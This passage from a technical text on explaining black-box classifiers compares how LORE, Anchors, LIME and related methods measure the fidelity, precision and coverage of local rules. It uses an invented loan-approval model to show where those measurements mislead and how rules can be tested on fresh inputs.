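In the best case, the drop is negligible. Suppose the black box's output depends on a single limit, and $n$ neighbours lie at random along a feature whose range has length 1. The tree cuts midway between the closest neighbours on either side of the limit, so it is right about all of them. The distance from the limit to the closest neighbour on each side averages about $1/n$, and the cut misses the limit by half the difference between the two distances:

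$$\mathbb{E}\big[\text{error on fresh neighbours}\big]\approx\frac{1}{2n}$$

A tree trained on 1,000 neighbours would disagree with the model on about 0.05% of new neighbours. The error grows when the boundary slants or involves many features, because the tree then needs more cuts and has fewer neighbours to place each cut.

Two of LORE's own results suggest that the drop is not negligible. First, the genetic search penalises copies of the instance being explained, so the instance is normally missing from the training neighbours and can serve as a test point. It should be easy to predict because it lies at the centre of the neighbourhood, but the tree was wrong about it 3.8% of the time, averaged over all datasets and black boxes, compared with about 0.7% for the training neighbours. Second, Guidotti and colleagues found that the number of neighbours affected the hit rate but not the fidelity.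 This is expected of a training score, because a tree can fit a small sample as closely as a large one.

The analyst can generate a fresh sample instead of drawing one from real data. Running the genetic search again with a different random seed produces a second neighbourhood on which to score the first tree, and takes another 10,000 or so queries. LORE_sa, the later version that merges five trees, already produces a neighbourhood for each tree, so scoring each tree on the other four neighbourhoods would need no more queries. Both tests remove only the effect of memorising, because the new neighbours come from the same generator.

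### Why counterfactual rules score so much lower

A good tree can produce both the fidelity of 0.993 and the much lower counterfactual hit of 0.588. LORE builds the counterfactual instance by changing each feature only as far as the rule requires, so the instance lies just beyond the tree's threshold. Suppose the black box grants loans to applicants who earn more than 900, and the tree's threshold is 890 or 910 with equal probability. Few neighbours fall between 890 and 910, so fidelity stays high. However, the black box refuses an applicant who earns just over 890 and grants the loan to one who earns just over 910. The counterfactual hit is therefore 50%, however small the error in the threshold.

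The measure tests whether the smallest suggested change is enough, which is much stricter than testing whether the rule is broadly right. When that change fails, an analyst can try a value further past the threshold. If an income of 950 leads to a loan, the rule is right about income and only the threshold is slightly off. If it doesn't, the tree probably does not match the black box. LORE_sa tests each counterfactual instance on the black box and does not return those that fail, although the rule behind a failed instance can still appear in the explanation.

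Counterfactual fidelity was also low, at 0.756, even though it covers whole regions and not just their edges. Averages over the whole neighbourhood can hide errors in small leaves. If a leaf contains eight of 1,000 neighbours and the tree is wrong about four of them, the tree's overall agreement with the model falls by only 0.4 percentage points. But if the path to that leaf needs the fewest changes, LORE will return that path as advice, and the advice will be wrong half the time.

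### Which neighbourhood trains the best tree

To find out whether the genetic search was worth its cost, Guidotti and colleagues compared it with four simpler neighbourhoods on *adult*, *compas* and *german*. The black boxes were random forests, neural networks and SVMs. The figures are averages over all combinations:

| Neighbourhood | Hit | Fidelity | Counterfactual fidelity | Counterfactual hit |
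|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic search (LORE) | 0.962 | 0.993 | 0.756 | 0.588 |
| 100 nearest test inputs | 0.924 | 0.855 | 0.583 | 0.349 |
| The same plus random inputs | 0.946 | 0.904 | 0.712 | 0.494 |
| The same, then a selection of these | 0.916 | 0.869 | 0.708 | 0.501 |
| Nearest plus random inputs, with some repeated to balance the outputs | 0.968 | 0.965 | 0.733 | 0.491 |

The scores in the fidelity column can't be compared directly, because each tree was scored on its own set of neighbours. Repeating some inputs to balance the outputs raised fidelity from 0.904 to 0.965, about two thirds of the way to LORE's score, without adding any new information about the black box. Part of that rise may come from using F1, which is sensitive to the balance of outputs, and part from scoring the tree on repeated inputs.

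The hits are easier to compare, because every tree was tested on the same instances. The balanced sample's hit was slightly higher than LORE's. The genetic search did no better than simple repetition at the instance itself, but it was clearly better at finding changes that reverse the output, with a counterfactual hit of 0.588 against 0.501 for the next best. This is the best evidence in the table for the genetic search, because each change was checked against the black box.

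### Rules against linear surrogates

Guidotti and colleagues then compared LORE's hit with LIME's. For LIME, they tried explanations with two to ten features and kept the best score. Each cell gives LORE's figure first:

| Black box | *german* | *compas* | *adult* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.925 / 0.880 | 0.941 / 0.826 | 0.901 / 0.824 |
| Neural network | 0.980 / 1.000 | 0.987 / 0.902 | 0.918 / 0.998 |
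| SVM | 1.000 / 0.966 | 0.997 / 0.900 | 0.985 / 0.987 |

LORE scored higher than LIME in six of nine cases, including all those with random forests. LIME scored slightly higher for the SVM on *adult*, and also led for the neural networks on *german* and *adult*. Its eight-point lead for the neural network on *adult* weakens the claim by Guidotti and colleagues that LORE's score is close to 1 even where LIME does better.

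They also report higher fidelity for LORE than for LIME, but they again measured each method on its own set of neighbours. LIME's neighbours were far apart and sparse around the instance, while LORE's formed a compact cluster. A linear surrogate that fits LIME's wide region badly might fit LORE's small one well, and LORE's tree might do worse on LIME's neighbours than on its own.

Rasouli and Yu repeated the comparison while testing their own method, EXPLAN. They had a stake in EXPLAN's results but not in whether LORE beat LIME, so this is the closest of these experiments to an outside check. Their black boxes were gradient boosting, logistic regression and neural networks, on the same three datasets. LORE scored higher than LIME on the instance in eight of nine cases. The exception was logistic regression on *german*, where LIME scored 0.940 and LORE 0.910. This is expected, because logistic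 regression has a straight boundary in the features it receives.

The two experiments ranked the methods differently for the neural network on *adult*. LIME scored higher in the first (0.998 to 0.918) but lower in the second (0.859 to 0.977). Guidotti and colleagues trained their networks with a non-default optimiser, while Rasouli and Yu used the default settings, so the two networks may have had quite different boundaries. A ranking of explanation methods for neural networks on *adult* may therefore reflect the particular network trained more than neural networks in general.

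EXPLAN scored at least 0.990 on the instance in all nine cases, always higher than LORE. Part of this lead may arise because EXPLAN's tree is trained on the instance being tested, whereas LORE's normally is not. EXPLAN adds the instance to its sample and always keeps the cluster that contains it. On the neighbours used to train each tree, the methods were nearly level. LORE had the higher fidelity in five cases and EXPLAN in four, with all figures between 0.942 and 0.996.

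LIME's fidelity in the same experiment ranged from 0.919 down to 0.037. The lowest was for the neural network on *german*, where LIME scored 0.930 on the instances themselves. Rasouli and Yu attribute the low figures mainly to unbalanced neighbourhoods. A surrogate that gives every neighbour the most common output has an F1 of zero for the rarer output, even if it nearly always agrees with the black box. A fidelity of 0.037 therefore doesn't mean that LIME nearly always contradicted the black box.

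### Results for LORE_sa and LUX

In 2022, Guidotti and colleagues compared LORE_sa with other methods on ten tabular datasets and four kinds of black box. This time they measured fidelity as plain agreement, still on each method's own neighbours:

| Method | Fidelity |
|---|---|
| LORE_sa, pooled version | 0.999 |
| LORE | 0.996 |
| LORE_sa | 0.992 |
| MAPLE | 0.949 |
| Anchors | 0.912 |
| LIME | 0.904 |
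| Bayesian rule list | 0.869 |

MAPLE fits a linear model to inputs that a random forest selects, and a Bayesian rule list is an ordered series of if-then rules. The three versions of LORE score so close to 1 that the measure can't separate them. A statistical test found that LORE_sa's lead over the competitors was significant, which makes chance an unlikely explanation, but the test can't correct for differences in the inputs on which the methods were tested.

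The fidelity figure for Anchors also measures something different, apparently only how well the rule matches the model on inputs that meet its conditions. An anchor gives no output for other inputs, so it has no fidelity over a whole neighbourhood. Its fidelity in the table, 0.912, is identical to its reported precision, down to the standard deviation of 0.21. The two methods can be compared on precision, and in the same experiments Anchors scored 0.912 and LORE_sa 0.772, even though Guidotti and colleagues claim that LORE_sa did better.

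Some of LORE_sa's high fidelity may come from easy neighbourhoods. In a separate experiment on *german*, its trees had a fidelity of 1.00. The average rule covered 87% of the neighbours with a precision of 1.00, so the sample was unbalanced, with at least 87% of the neighbours sharing the same output. A surrogate that always predicted this output would have had a fidelity of at least 0.87. The rules had 0.98 conditions on average, so some were empty and gave the applicant no reason for the decision.

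Guidotti and colleagues also built black boxes whose logic they could read, so they could check each explanation against the true one. They generated 700 datasets for rule-based black boxes and 700 for linear ones, with between two and 128 features, some of them pure noise. Each dataset had 10,000 inputs, and they explained the predictions for 1,000 of them. They again used F1 to compare the features in each explanation with those in the true one. LORE_sa scored highest with up to 16 features. With more features, it scored about the same as LIME and SHAP on rule-based black boxes and slightly lower on linear ones.

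This test avoids the problem of different neighbours because the correct answer doesn't depend on a sample. But it checks only which features an explanation names. If the true rule is "income over 900" and the explanation is "income over 300", the score is perfect, although the second rule is wrong about everyone who earns between 300 and 900. The measure can also give a good short rule a low score when many features matter. If a linear black box uses 16 features and a rule names four of them, F1 is 0.4, even if those four are enough to fix the output near the instance. The results support the claim that LORE_sa finds relevant features in small tables, but the accuracy of its thresholds remains untested.

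*Local Universal Explainer (LUX)* distinguishes local fidelity, measured on the data that satisfy the rule, from global fidelity, measured on a larger set such as the whole test set or a chosen neighbourhood. It reports higher global fidelity than LORE, EXPLAN and Anchors in a benchmark run by LUX's own developers. Testing every method on the same real data is fairer than testing each on its own neighbours, but it still favours LUX, which trains mostly on real data, over methods that aim to be accurate only near one instance. A high global score also doesn't guarantee accuracy near the instance being explained, where the reader will use the rule first.

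### Separating the rules from the samples

LORE differs from LIME in both its tree and its genetic search, so when LORE beats LIME, either or both could be the cause. Separating their effects requires an experiment that changes only one of them.

The comparison of five neighbourhoods changed only the sample, and so did an experiment with LORE_sa in 2022. Guidotti and colleagues replaced the genetic search with random sampling and kept the rest of the method:

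| | Fidelity, genetic | Fidelity, random |
|---|---|---|
| *adult* | 0.99 | 0.87 |
| *compas* | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| *german* | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| Random forests | 0.97 | 0.76 |
| Deep neural networks | 0.99 | 0.85 |

The differences are large, but each tree was again scored on its own neighbours, and the genetic ones may have been easier to classify. On *compas*, genetic neighbours with the instance's output were on average about 46% as far from it as those with the other output, compared with about 86% for random neighbours. These figures follow from silhouette scores of 0.54 and 0.14, which measure how well the two groups separate. A wider gap between the groups gives a tree more places to split them without error, so a perfect score on such a sample doesn't show that the split is near the black box's decision boundary. Scoring both trees on both samples would have shown whether the genetic neighbours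 were easier.

An experiment by Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026) changed only the surrogate. They kept LIME's sampling and fitted a linear model, an ordinary tree and their own softened tree, NDT-LIME, on eight datasets. The black box was always a neural network with four hidden layers. They measured fidelity as $R^2$, the share of the variance in the black box's outputs that the surrogate accounts for:

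| Dataset | Linear | Tree | Softened tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.527 | 0.686 | 0.785 |
| Iris | 0.554 | 0.777 | 0.860 |
| Wine | 0.321 | 0.395 | 0.518 |
| Digits | 0.243 | 0.440 | 0.577 |
| Forest cover | 0.362 | 0.556 | 0.632 |
| California housing | 0.297 | 0.890 | 0.960 |
| Diabetes | 0.886 | 0.562 | 0.920 |
| Ames housing | 0.865 | 0.506 | 0.713 |

The ordinary tree beat the linear surrogate on six datasets and lost on two, by more than 30 points each time. On those two, the linear surrogate explained over 86% of the variance, so the black box was probably close to linear near most instances. A tree approximates a slope with steps, and it does this poorly when it has only a few. This is consistent with the earlier advice to fit a line first and look for rules only if the line falls short.

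This is the clearest evidence here that the form of the surrogate matters in its own right, but the trees may have had an advantage. The definition of fidelity allows scoring on the training samples, where trees can follow accidental patterns more closely than a line can. The softened tree's lead also doesn't carry over fully to rules.

In the HF-LIME experiments described earlier, Shrestha and colleagues changed the sample and the surrogate in turn and found that better sampling and a non-linear surrogate can each raise fidelity, though their non-linear surrogate was a spline, not a tree. These experiments do not measure how much of LORE's lead over LIME comes from each.

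### A fair fidelity test

A fair comparison scores every surrogate on every set of test samples. For the second invented lender, the rule beat the best line by 19 points on samples within 10 of the applicant, but both were perfect on samples within 5. Comparing the rule's score on the smaller region with the line's score on the larger one would exaggerate the benefit of rules.

1. Choose the test inputs before running any method. Include draws within a fixed distance of the instance and fresh neighbours from each method's generator, and score every surrogate on all of them. Keep training neighbours and copies of the instance out.
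2. Give every method the same number of queries. LORE uses about 10,000 for one explanation, so LIME should be allowed as many.
3. Fit both a linear surrogate and a tree to each method's training sample. Differences between surrogates on the same sample are due to their form, and differences between samples with the same surrogate are due to sampling.
4. Report plain agreement, the share of the commonest output, and the agreement for each output separately. A single F1 score hides which of these has changed.
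5. Measure the rule's precision and coverage on the test inputs, and treat Anchors the same way. Don't enter an anchor's precision in a column for the fidelity of whole surrogates.
6. Sample inputs that satisfy each counterfactual rule and query the black box on them. Test the smallest suggested change separately, along with a slightly larger one.
7. Count every failure. If a tree disagrees with the black box about the instance and the method starts again, report how often this happened and include the extra queries.
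8. Repeat the test with several random seeds, many instances and more than one trained version of each black box. With 1,000 test inputs and an agreement of 95%, chance alone accounts for about 1.4 points either way on one instance, so smaller differences there mean little.

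## Testing whether a rule holds for other inputs

People apply a rule to inputs other than the one it explains. Ribeiro and colleagues argue that because an anchor is a rule with stated conditions, its user knows exactly when it applies to another input. They contrast this with a LIME explanation that gives the word "not" a positive weight because the review contains "not bad". The explanation doesn't state which other inputs that weight applies to, so a reader who applied it to a review containing "not good" would expect the wrong label.

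However, a rule can state clearly which inputs it covers and still be wrong for many of them. The rule "if income is over 50, then approve" covers every applicant with an income over 50, but the second invented lender refuses those whose debt is over 50 or under 10. If incomes and debts vary uniformly from 0 to 100, the rule is wrong for 60% of the applicants it covers. An analyst can find this out only by checking the black box's outputs for such applicants.

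### The loan rule outside its neighbourhood

The two-condition rule for this lender, "if income is over 50 and debt is at most 50, then approve", had a precision of 100% in its neighbourhood. The samples lay within 10 of an applicant with an income of 55 and a debt of 45, so none had an income above 65 or a debt below 35. The rule has no such limits, so it also applies to somebody who earns 90 and owes 5, whom the model refuses.

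The table compares this rule with two narrower versions. In the "uniform" population, incomes and debts are spread uniformly from 0 to 100. The "low-debt" population has the same income distribution, but half of the applicants have debts spread uniformly below 10 and the other half from 10 to 100.

| Rule for approval | Inputs | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income over 50, debt at most 50 | Neighbourhood | 100% | 56% |
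| Income over 50, debt at most 50 | Uniform | 80% | 25% |
| Income over 50, debt at most 50 | Low-debt | 31% | 36% |
| Income 50 to 65, debt 35 to 50 | Uniform | 100% | 2.25% |
| Income 50 to 65, debt 35 to 50 | Low-debt | 100% | 1.25% |
| Income over 50, debt 10 to 50 | Uniform | 100% | 20% |

In the uniform population, a fifth of the applicants who satisfy the original rule have debts under 10, and the model refuses them all. In the low-debt population, 50% of high earners have debts under 10 and another 22% have debts between 10 and 50. The model approves only the second group, so the rule's precision is 22/72, or 31%. Its coverage rises because more applicants meet its conditions.

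Adding the limits of the sampled box to the rule restores its precision in both populations, but leaves it with very low coverage. Mullins also recommends bounded rules, for a different reason, when a feature has no natural limits and nobody knows the distribution of inputs. If coverage is measured by volume, every rule without an upper limit on income has infinite coverage, so the analyst cannot tell which of two such rules is wider. The drawback is that bounded rules need at least one extra condition for every unbounded feature.

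Setting limits only on the features that appear in the rule may not be enough. Even if the rule doesn't mention age, a sample made up entirely of people in their thirties gives the analyst no evidence about an applicant of 70. A safe rule would need limits on every feature that varied in the sample, and few people could read a rule with 20 features.

More queries can recover some of the lost coverage. An analyst could extend the box step by step, test each new strip, and stop when refusals appear at debts below 10. The resulting rule, in the last row of the table, covers almost nine times as many applicants as the sampled box and still has no exceptions.

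### Anchors on held-out data

The best evidence that rules transfer to real inputs comes from the 2018 paper on Anchors. Ribeiro and colleagues split each of three datasets, *adult* (incomes), *rcdv* (rearrests after prison) and *lending* (loans that go bad), into training, validation and test sets. On each training set, they trained a logistic regression, an ensemble of 400 gradient-boosted trees and a small neural network. They then computed an anchor and a LIME explanation for every validation instance, and used each explanation to predict the model's outputs on the test set.

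They used an anchor to make a prediction only when a test input satisfied its rule. LIME has no such conditions, so they tried two ways of using it. The first applied each explanation to every test input. The second made a prediction only if the linear surrogate's probability was above a threshold, which they set separately for each dataset and model so that the precision matched that of anchors.

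| Dataset and model | Precision, anchors | Precision, LIME on every input | Coverage, anchors | Coverage, LIME with threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *adult*, logistic regression | 95.6% | 81.0% | 10.7% | 21.6% |
| *adult*, boosted trees | 96.2% | 81.0% | 9.7% | 20.2% |
| *adult*, neural network | 95.6% | 79.6% | 7.6% | 17.3% |
| *rcdv*, logistic regression | 95.8% | 76.6% | 6.8% | 17.3% |
| *rcdv*, boosted trees | 94.8% | 71.7% | 4.8% | 2.6% |
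| *rcdv*, neural network | 93.4% | 65.7% | 1.1% | 1.5% |
| *lending*, logistic regression | 99.7% | 80.2% | 28.6% | 12.2% |
| *lending*, boosted trees | 99.3% | 79.9% | 28.4% | 9.1% |
| *lending*, neural network | 96.7% | 77.0% | 16.6% | 5.4% |

The anchors' average precision was between 93.4% and 99.7%. It fell below the 95% target in only two of the nine cases, by no more than two points. LIME's precision was between 65.7% and 81.0%. The two ranges are not directly comparable, because LIME was used to predict every test input, while each anchor was used only for the inputs that satisfied it.

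The comparison at equal precision is fairer, and it has no clear winner. LIME covered more of the test set in five cases, and anchors covered more in four, including all three *lending* cases. LIME had an advantage because Ribeiro and colleagues chose its thresholds by looking at the test set. The thresholds ranged from 67% to 91%, so a user could not guess the right one. Limiting LIME by distance from the instance gave strictly worse results.

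Linear explanations therefore also contain information about other inputs, but without the right threshold, a user can't tell which ones. An analyst could use separate real data to choose a threshold and publish it with the weights. The experiment didn't test this, so it doesn't show how much coverage would remain.

An average precision of 95.6% could come from anchors that are all close to that figure, or from a mixture of perfect anchors and a few that fail for half of their inputs. Low coverage also makes each anchor's precision uncertain. If a test set contained 1,000 inputs, an anchor with a coverage of 1.1% would apply to about 11 of them, and one mismatch would lower its precision by nine points. Some anchors may have applied to no test inputs, and Ribeiro and colleagues do not explain how they would treat these. All three parts of each dataset came from the same source, so the results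 don't show whether the anchors would hold if the population changed.

### Where the samples came from

Anchors did well partly because the search sampled from validation rows, which resemble the test set, rather than from a small neighborhood around the instance. Features outside the rule therefore varied across the whole population during the search, so the search rejected rules that held only when those features stayed close to the instance's values.

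Suppose the sampler for the loan rule drew debts of at most 50 from a uniform population of applicants. A fifth of these debts would be under 10, so the search would estimate the rule's precision at 80% and reject the rule at a threshold of 95%. It would then have to narrow the range of debts, if the cut points allowed this.

These samples still combine values from different people, which can distort the estimated precision, but the held-out results suggest the errors were small on average for these datasets. The results don't apply to text and images, where the samples don't come from real rows.

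### Precision and coverage from different inputs

Guidotti and colleagues compared LORE with Anchors in 2018 and found that LORE's rules had similar precision and consistently higher coverage. But they measured precision on synthetic neighbours and coverage on real instances, so neither figure measures how often the black box's output matches the rule's for real inputs that satisfy the rule.

The loan rule would do well in such a comparison, with a precision of 100% on its neighbours and a coverage of 25% in the uniform population. It correctly predicts approval for 20% of all applicants in that population, though a reader might conclude from these figures that it does so for 25%. In the low-debt population, the rule would look even better, with a coverage of 36%, but it would correctly predict approval for only 11% of applicants.

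A rule's precision on neighbours can also be lower than its precision on real inputs, because LORE aims for balanced neighbourhoods and real populations are often unbalanced. Suppose a refusal rule applies to 90% of the neighbours that the model refuses and 10% of those it approves. In a balanced neighbourhood, its precision is 90%. If these two rates are the same for real applicants and the model refuses 90% of them, the rule's precision rises to about 99%. In the same population, an approval rule that applies to 90% of approved applicants and 10% of refused ones would drop from 90% to 50%.

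Guidotti and colleagues could have measured precision on real inputs, since they had the rules, the test set and the black box. However, the test set wasn't entirely fresh, because the genetic search drew its random feature values from the distribution of the test instances.

### How many inputs a test needs

A direct test of a rule is simple. The analyst collects inputs from the population in which people will use the rule and keeps those that satisfy its conditions. The next step is to query the black box on these inputs and count the outputs that differ from the rule's. If the rule's true precision were 95%, the chance that $n$ independent inputs would all match is $0.95^n$, which first falls below 5% at $n=59$:

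$$0.95^{59}\approx 0.048$$

If a rule makes no errors on 59 fresh inputs that satisfy it, the analyst can be 95% confident that its precision is at least 95%. The test takes only 59 queries, but finding the inputs can be difficult. At the highest coverage in the Anchors experiment, 28.6%, the analyst would need to collect about 210 inputs to find 59 that qualify. At the lowest, 1.1%, the analyst would need about 5,400.

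Allowing no errors means that many good rules fail. A rule with a true precision of 99% passes only 55% of the time. A larger test can allow a few errors and still give the same confidence:

| Errors allowed | Inputs that satisfy the rule | Inputs to collect at 28.6% coverage | Inputs to collect at 1.1% coverage | Chance that a rule with 99% precision passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 210 | 5,400 | 55% |
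| 1 | 93 | 330 | 8,500 | 76% |
| 2 | 124 | 430 | 11,300 | 87% |
| 5 | 208 | 730 | 18,900 | 98% |

The analyst should choose a row before the test. Someone who finds one error among 59 inputs and keeps collecting until the rule passes a later row has more than a 5% chance of accepting a bad rule. Testing many rules also raises the chance of accepting a bad one. If 20 rules all had a precision of just under 95%, about one would pass by luck. To keep the chance of any such mistake below 5%, each rule would need 117 inputs without an error.

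With fewer inputs, the analyst can report a weaker result. If all $n$ inputs match, they support a precision of at least $0.05^{1/n}$, which is 86% for 20 inputs and 74% for 10.

The test inputs must be fresh because the search favors rules that do well on the inputs used to compare them. Suppose the search tests 1,000 candidate rules on 59 inputs each, and every rule has a true precision of 90%. Each rule has only a 0.2% chance of matching the black box on all 59, but if the results are independent, there is an 86% chance that at least one rule will. The search would select that rule, and testing it again on the same inputs would give the same perfect score. On 59 fresh inputs, it would make about six errors on average. The analyst should also exclude inputs that were used to set the cut points for numerical features or to train the black box, since a model can behave differently on its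 training examples than on new ones.

Testing a rule on new inputs sampled from the old neighbourhood is not enough either. The loan rule would pass every such test. If each test instead used 59 applicants who satisfy the rule, drawn from the uniform population, the model's decisions would match the rule's prediction for all 59 in only about one test in 500,000.

If two anchors with opposite outputs apply to the same input, at least one must be wrong about it, and this shows an error without any queries to the model. Ribeiro and colleagues expect such conflicts to be rare, but suggest alerting the user when one occurs and perhaps raising the precision threshold.

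### Testing an explanation method as a whole

An analyst may want to know how far to trust a method's rules in general before using any particular one. Dasgupta and colleagues average sufficiency over many inputs, and they also measure consistency. For an anchor, sufficiency is its precision on the target population. Consistency concerns only inputs for which the method gives the same explanation.

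They illustrate both with a 38-year-old man in the *adult* data who works in farming or fishing. The black box, a set of boosted trees, predicts that he earns 50,000 dollars or less. They computed an anchor for him at each of two precision thresholds and counted matching outputs in the test set:

| Threshold | Inputs that satisfy the anchor | Same output | Inputs that receive the same anchor | Same output |
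|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7,438 | 7,049 (94.8%) | 2,364 | 2,364 (100%) |
| 0.95 | 1,690 | 1,655 (97.9%) | 53 | 53 (100%) |

Both anchors have perfect consistency, but this is little evidence that their rules hold for other inputs. Finding out which inputs receive an anchor requires explaining each input, which involves querying the black box on it. Someone who applies an old rule to a new applicant hasn't explained that applicant's prediction, so they need to know the rule's sufficiency.

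A rule can predict the model's outputs on new inputs and still explain them poorly. The stricter anchor clearly holds for other inputs, with 35 exceptions among 1,690, but one of its three conditions is that the survey weight is at most 116,736. This weight estimates how many people the census record represents, so it isn't useful information about the man.

To estimate sufficiency for a whole method, Dasgupta and colleagues explain $n$ real inputs and compare each with the others that satisfy its explanation:

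$$\widehat{M}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}(N_i>1)\,\frac{M_i-1}{N_i-1}$$

Here $N_i$ is the number of inputs that satisfy the explanation of input $i$, and $M_i$ is the number of these with the same output as input $i$. Subtracting 1 leaves out input $i$. An explanation that no other input satisfies contributes zero to the estimate.

This choice is cautious, but it doesn't distinguish rules that fail from rules that couldn't be tested. On samples of 1,000 film reviews, with a linear sentiment model as the black box, Anchors had an estimated sufficiency of 0.61. Highlighting the first word of each review scored 0.48, and highlighting the word with the largest weight in the model scored 0.71. Highlighting every word scored 0 because no other review contained all the highlighted words, even though such an explanation can't be wrong. The score of 0.61 therefore doesn't confirm the 95% target,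 but it also doesn't mean that anchors fail for 39% of the new reviews that satisfy them.

More data reduces the problem slowly. In another experiment, Dasgupta and colleagues used decision trees to explain their own outputs, so the true sufficiency was 1. A few records were enough for an accurate estimate when the tree had 64 leaves, but with 2,048 leaves the estimate reached 0.9 only after 4,300 records. They also prove that if every explanation is different, no finite sample can distinguish a method with a sufficiency of 1 from one with a sufficiency of 0.5.

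A method's score also depends on the population. Dasgupta and colleagues divided the *adult* data into one group with more low earners and another with more high earners, and estimated the consistency of four methods in each. Anchors scored highest in the first group (0.934) and SHAP in the second (0.885).

Measuring sufficiency requires knowing which inputs satisfy an explanation. *DISCRET* (2024), which explains estimates of treatment effects, therefore reports sufficiency only for methods that produce rules.

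### Rules that must hold throughout their region

An anchor can meet its precision threshold on average and still be wrong throughout part of its region. In the uniform population, the rule "if income is over 50 and debt is between 7.9 and 50, then approve" is a valid anchor with a precision of 95%, but the model refuses every applicant whose debt is between 7.9 and 10.

Amoukou and Brunel (2021), in *Consistent Sufficient Explanations and Minimal Local Rules*, avoid this by setting a stricter condition. They first look for the smallest set of features $S$ whose values are enough to keep the output the same with probability $\pi$. Then they find the largest rectangle $L$ that contains the instance and meets the same standard at every point:

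$$P\big(f(X)=f(x)\mid X_S=z_S\big)\ge\pi\qquad\text{for every } z_S\in L$$

Here $X$ is a random input from the data distribution, and $X_S$ denotes its values for the features in $S$. For the lender, $S$ contains income and debt. The rectangle must exclude debts below 10 because the probability of approval there is zero. The resulting rule is "income over 50, debt 10 to 50".

Such a rule also holds under some changes in the population. Its precision is an average of the probabilities in the formula, weighted by how common each combination of values is. If every probability is at least $\pi$, so is the average, whatever the weights. Precision therefore stays at or above $\pi$ even if some combinations of income and debt become more or less common. The rule can still fail if the model uses other features and their distribution changes among people with the same income and debt.

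The probabilities are hard to calculate exactly, so Amoukou and Brunel estimate them with a random forest fitted to the black box's outputs on real data. To ignore features outside $S$, they send an input down both branches whenever a tree splits on one of those features. The input then reaches several leaves, and the method uses the training inputs that belong to all of these leaves. The estimate is the share of these training inputs with the same output as the instance, averaged over the trees.

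The estimate provably approaches the true probability as the amount of data grows. But if few applicants owe less than 10, the forest might never separate them from those who owe slightly more, and the rule could include part of the bad strip. The method needs no further queries, which helps when the analyst has only a table of past outputs. An analyst who can query the black box should still check the edges of the rectangle.

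### Certifying a region with queries alone

The methods above need real data. In *Trust Regions for Explanations via Black-Box Probabilistic Certification*, Dhurandhar, Haldar and colleagues (2024) instead study how far an explanation holds when the analyst can only query the model. They centre a box on the instance, extending it the same distance, called the half-width, along every feature. They then look for the largest such box in which the explanation's fidelity stays above a chosen threshold at every point.

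The algorithm samples inputs from a box and queries the black box on each. If every input meets the threshold, it certifies the box and tries a larger one. If any input fails, it tries a box whose half-width is midway between those of the last certified box and the failed one. It samples only outside the last certified box to avoid querying that region again.

In the simplest version, the samples are uniform. If a share $F$ of the sampled region falls below the threshold, the chance that $Q$ samples all miss it is

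$$(1-F)^Q\le e^{-QF}$$

For the loan applicant, the surrogate "approve if income is over 50 and debt is at most 50, otherwise refuse" agrees with the model everywhere in a box of half-width 5 around the applicant. Increasing the half-width to 5.5 adds a corner where income is at most 50 and debt is over 50. There, the model approves and the surrogate refuses. This corner is 0.2% of the larger box, and the chance that none of 1,000 uniform samples falls in it is 13%. If the algorithm has already certified the smaller box and draws all 1,000 samples from the frame around it, the corner makes up 1.2% of the sampled space, and the chance of missing it falls to about 1 in 160,000.

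The analyst doesn't know $F$ in practice, so the guarantee depends on an estimate of it. Dhurandhar and colleagues tested their algorithm on a function whose correct answer they knew. With ten features, the correct half-width was 0.1, and uniform sampling found it with a budget of 10,000 queries per region. A version that samples around random centres returned an average half-width of 0.117, so it certified regions where the explanation was not good enough. They recommend using enough queries and averaging several runs.

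They also tested whether certified explanations could be reused on HELOC, a real credit dataset with 23 features. An explanation counted as applying to another customer if the customer's values for the 60% of features that LIME ranked highest fell within the explanation's box. Reusing explanations took less than 20% of the queries that LIME needs to explain every customer separately, and fidelity usually stayed above the threshold of 0.75. LIME's explanations were also closer to the certified one for customers inside the box, matching 85% of the top five features on average, compared with 77% for customers outside.

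These experiments used methods such as LIME and SHAP that assign importance to features, so they don't show how well the algorithm would work with rules. The definition allows for rule lists and trees, but the box's shape fits rules poorly because the box has to stop on all sides when it reaches the first error. For example, the largest certified box around the loan applicant covers 1% of the uniform population, while the rule "income over 50, debt 10 to 50" covers 20% without exceptions. Dhurandhar and colleagues note that their approach could also certify rectangles with different widths, but this would require more bookkeeping.

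Like a formal proof, the certificate is about every point in the box, so it doesn't depend on the population. However, an explanation can fail certification because of a combination of values that no customer has.

### Counting the exceptions

A formal proof can find one exception to a rule, but the rule may have one exception or millions. Model counting, a technique from logic, measures how many there are. The analyst writes the black box and the rule as a logical formula that is true only for inputs that satisfy the rule and receive a different output. A program then counts the solutions. If $\#$ stands for the number of inputs,

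$$\mathrm{prec}=1-\frac{\#\{\text{inputs that satisfy the rule and get another output}\}}{\#\{\text{inputs that satisfy the rule}\}}$$

In 2019, Narodytska and colleagues proposed assessing heuristic explanations such as anchors in this way. In the lender example, suppose incomes and debts are whole numbers from 0 to 100. The rule "income over 50, debt at most 50" then applies to 50 × 51 = 2,550 combinations. It fails for the 500 with a debt below 10, so its precision is 2,050/2,550, or about 80.4%.

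With many features, there are too many combinations to list, so counters approximate the number of solutions. ApproxMC does this by adding random constraints, each of which removes about half of the remaining solutions, until few enough are left to count. It then doubles that count once for each constraint added. If 12 solutions remain after 20 constraints, the estimate is $12\times2^{20}$, or about 12.6 million.

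This method doesn't work on a true black box, because the formula requires access to the model's internals. Dhurandhar and colleagues add that it works only for certain types of model and is hard to scale. Most of the work concerns binarized neural networks, whose weights and activations take only two values. *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks* (2025) presents a faster counter for these networks that also produces a certificate, which a separate program can use to check the result.

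An exact count can also differ from the precision users will see, because it gives every possible input the same weight. For the lender, it stays at about 80% even if most real applicants who satisfy the rule have debts below 10. To reflect a real population, the count would have to weight each input by how common it is.

Ordinary sampling is often accurate enough. *Locally-Minimal Probabilistic Explanations* (2023) checks precision by approximate counting for binarized networks and by sampling for random forests. It reports that the two methods gave similar results in preliminary tests for precision thresholds up to 0.97. Counting is more useful when exceptions are rarer. If one input in 10,000 is an exception, an analyst needs about 30,000 samples for a 95% chance of finding at least one.

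## Whether people can predict the model from its rules

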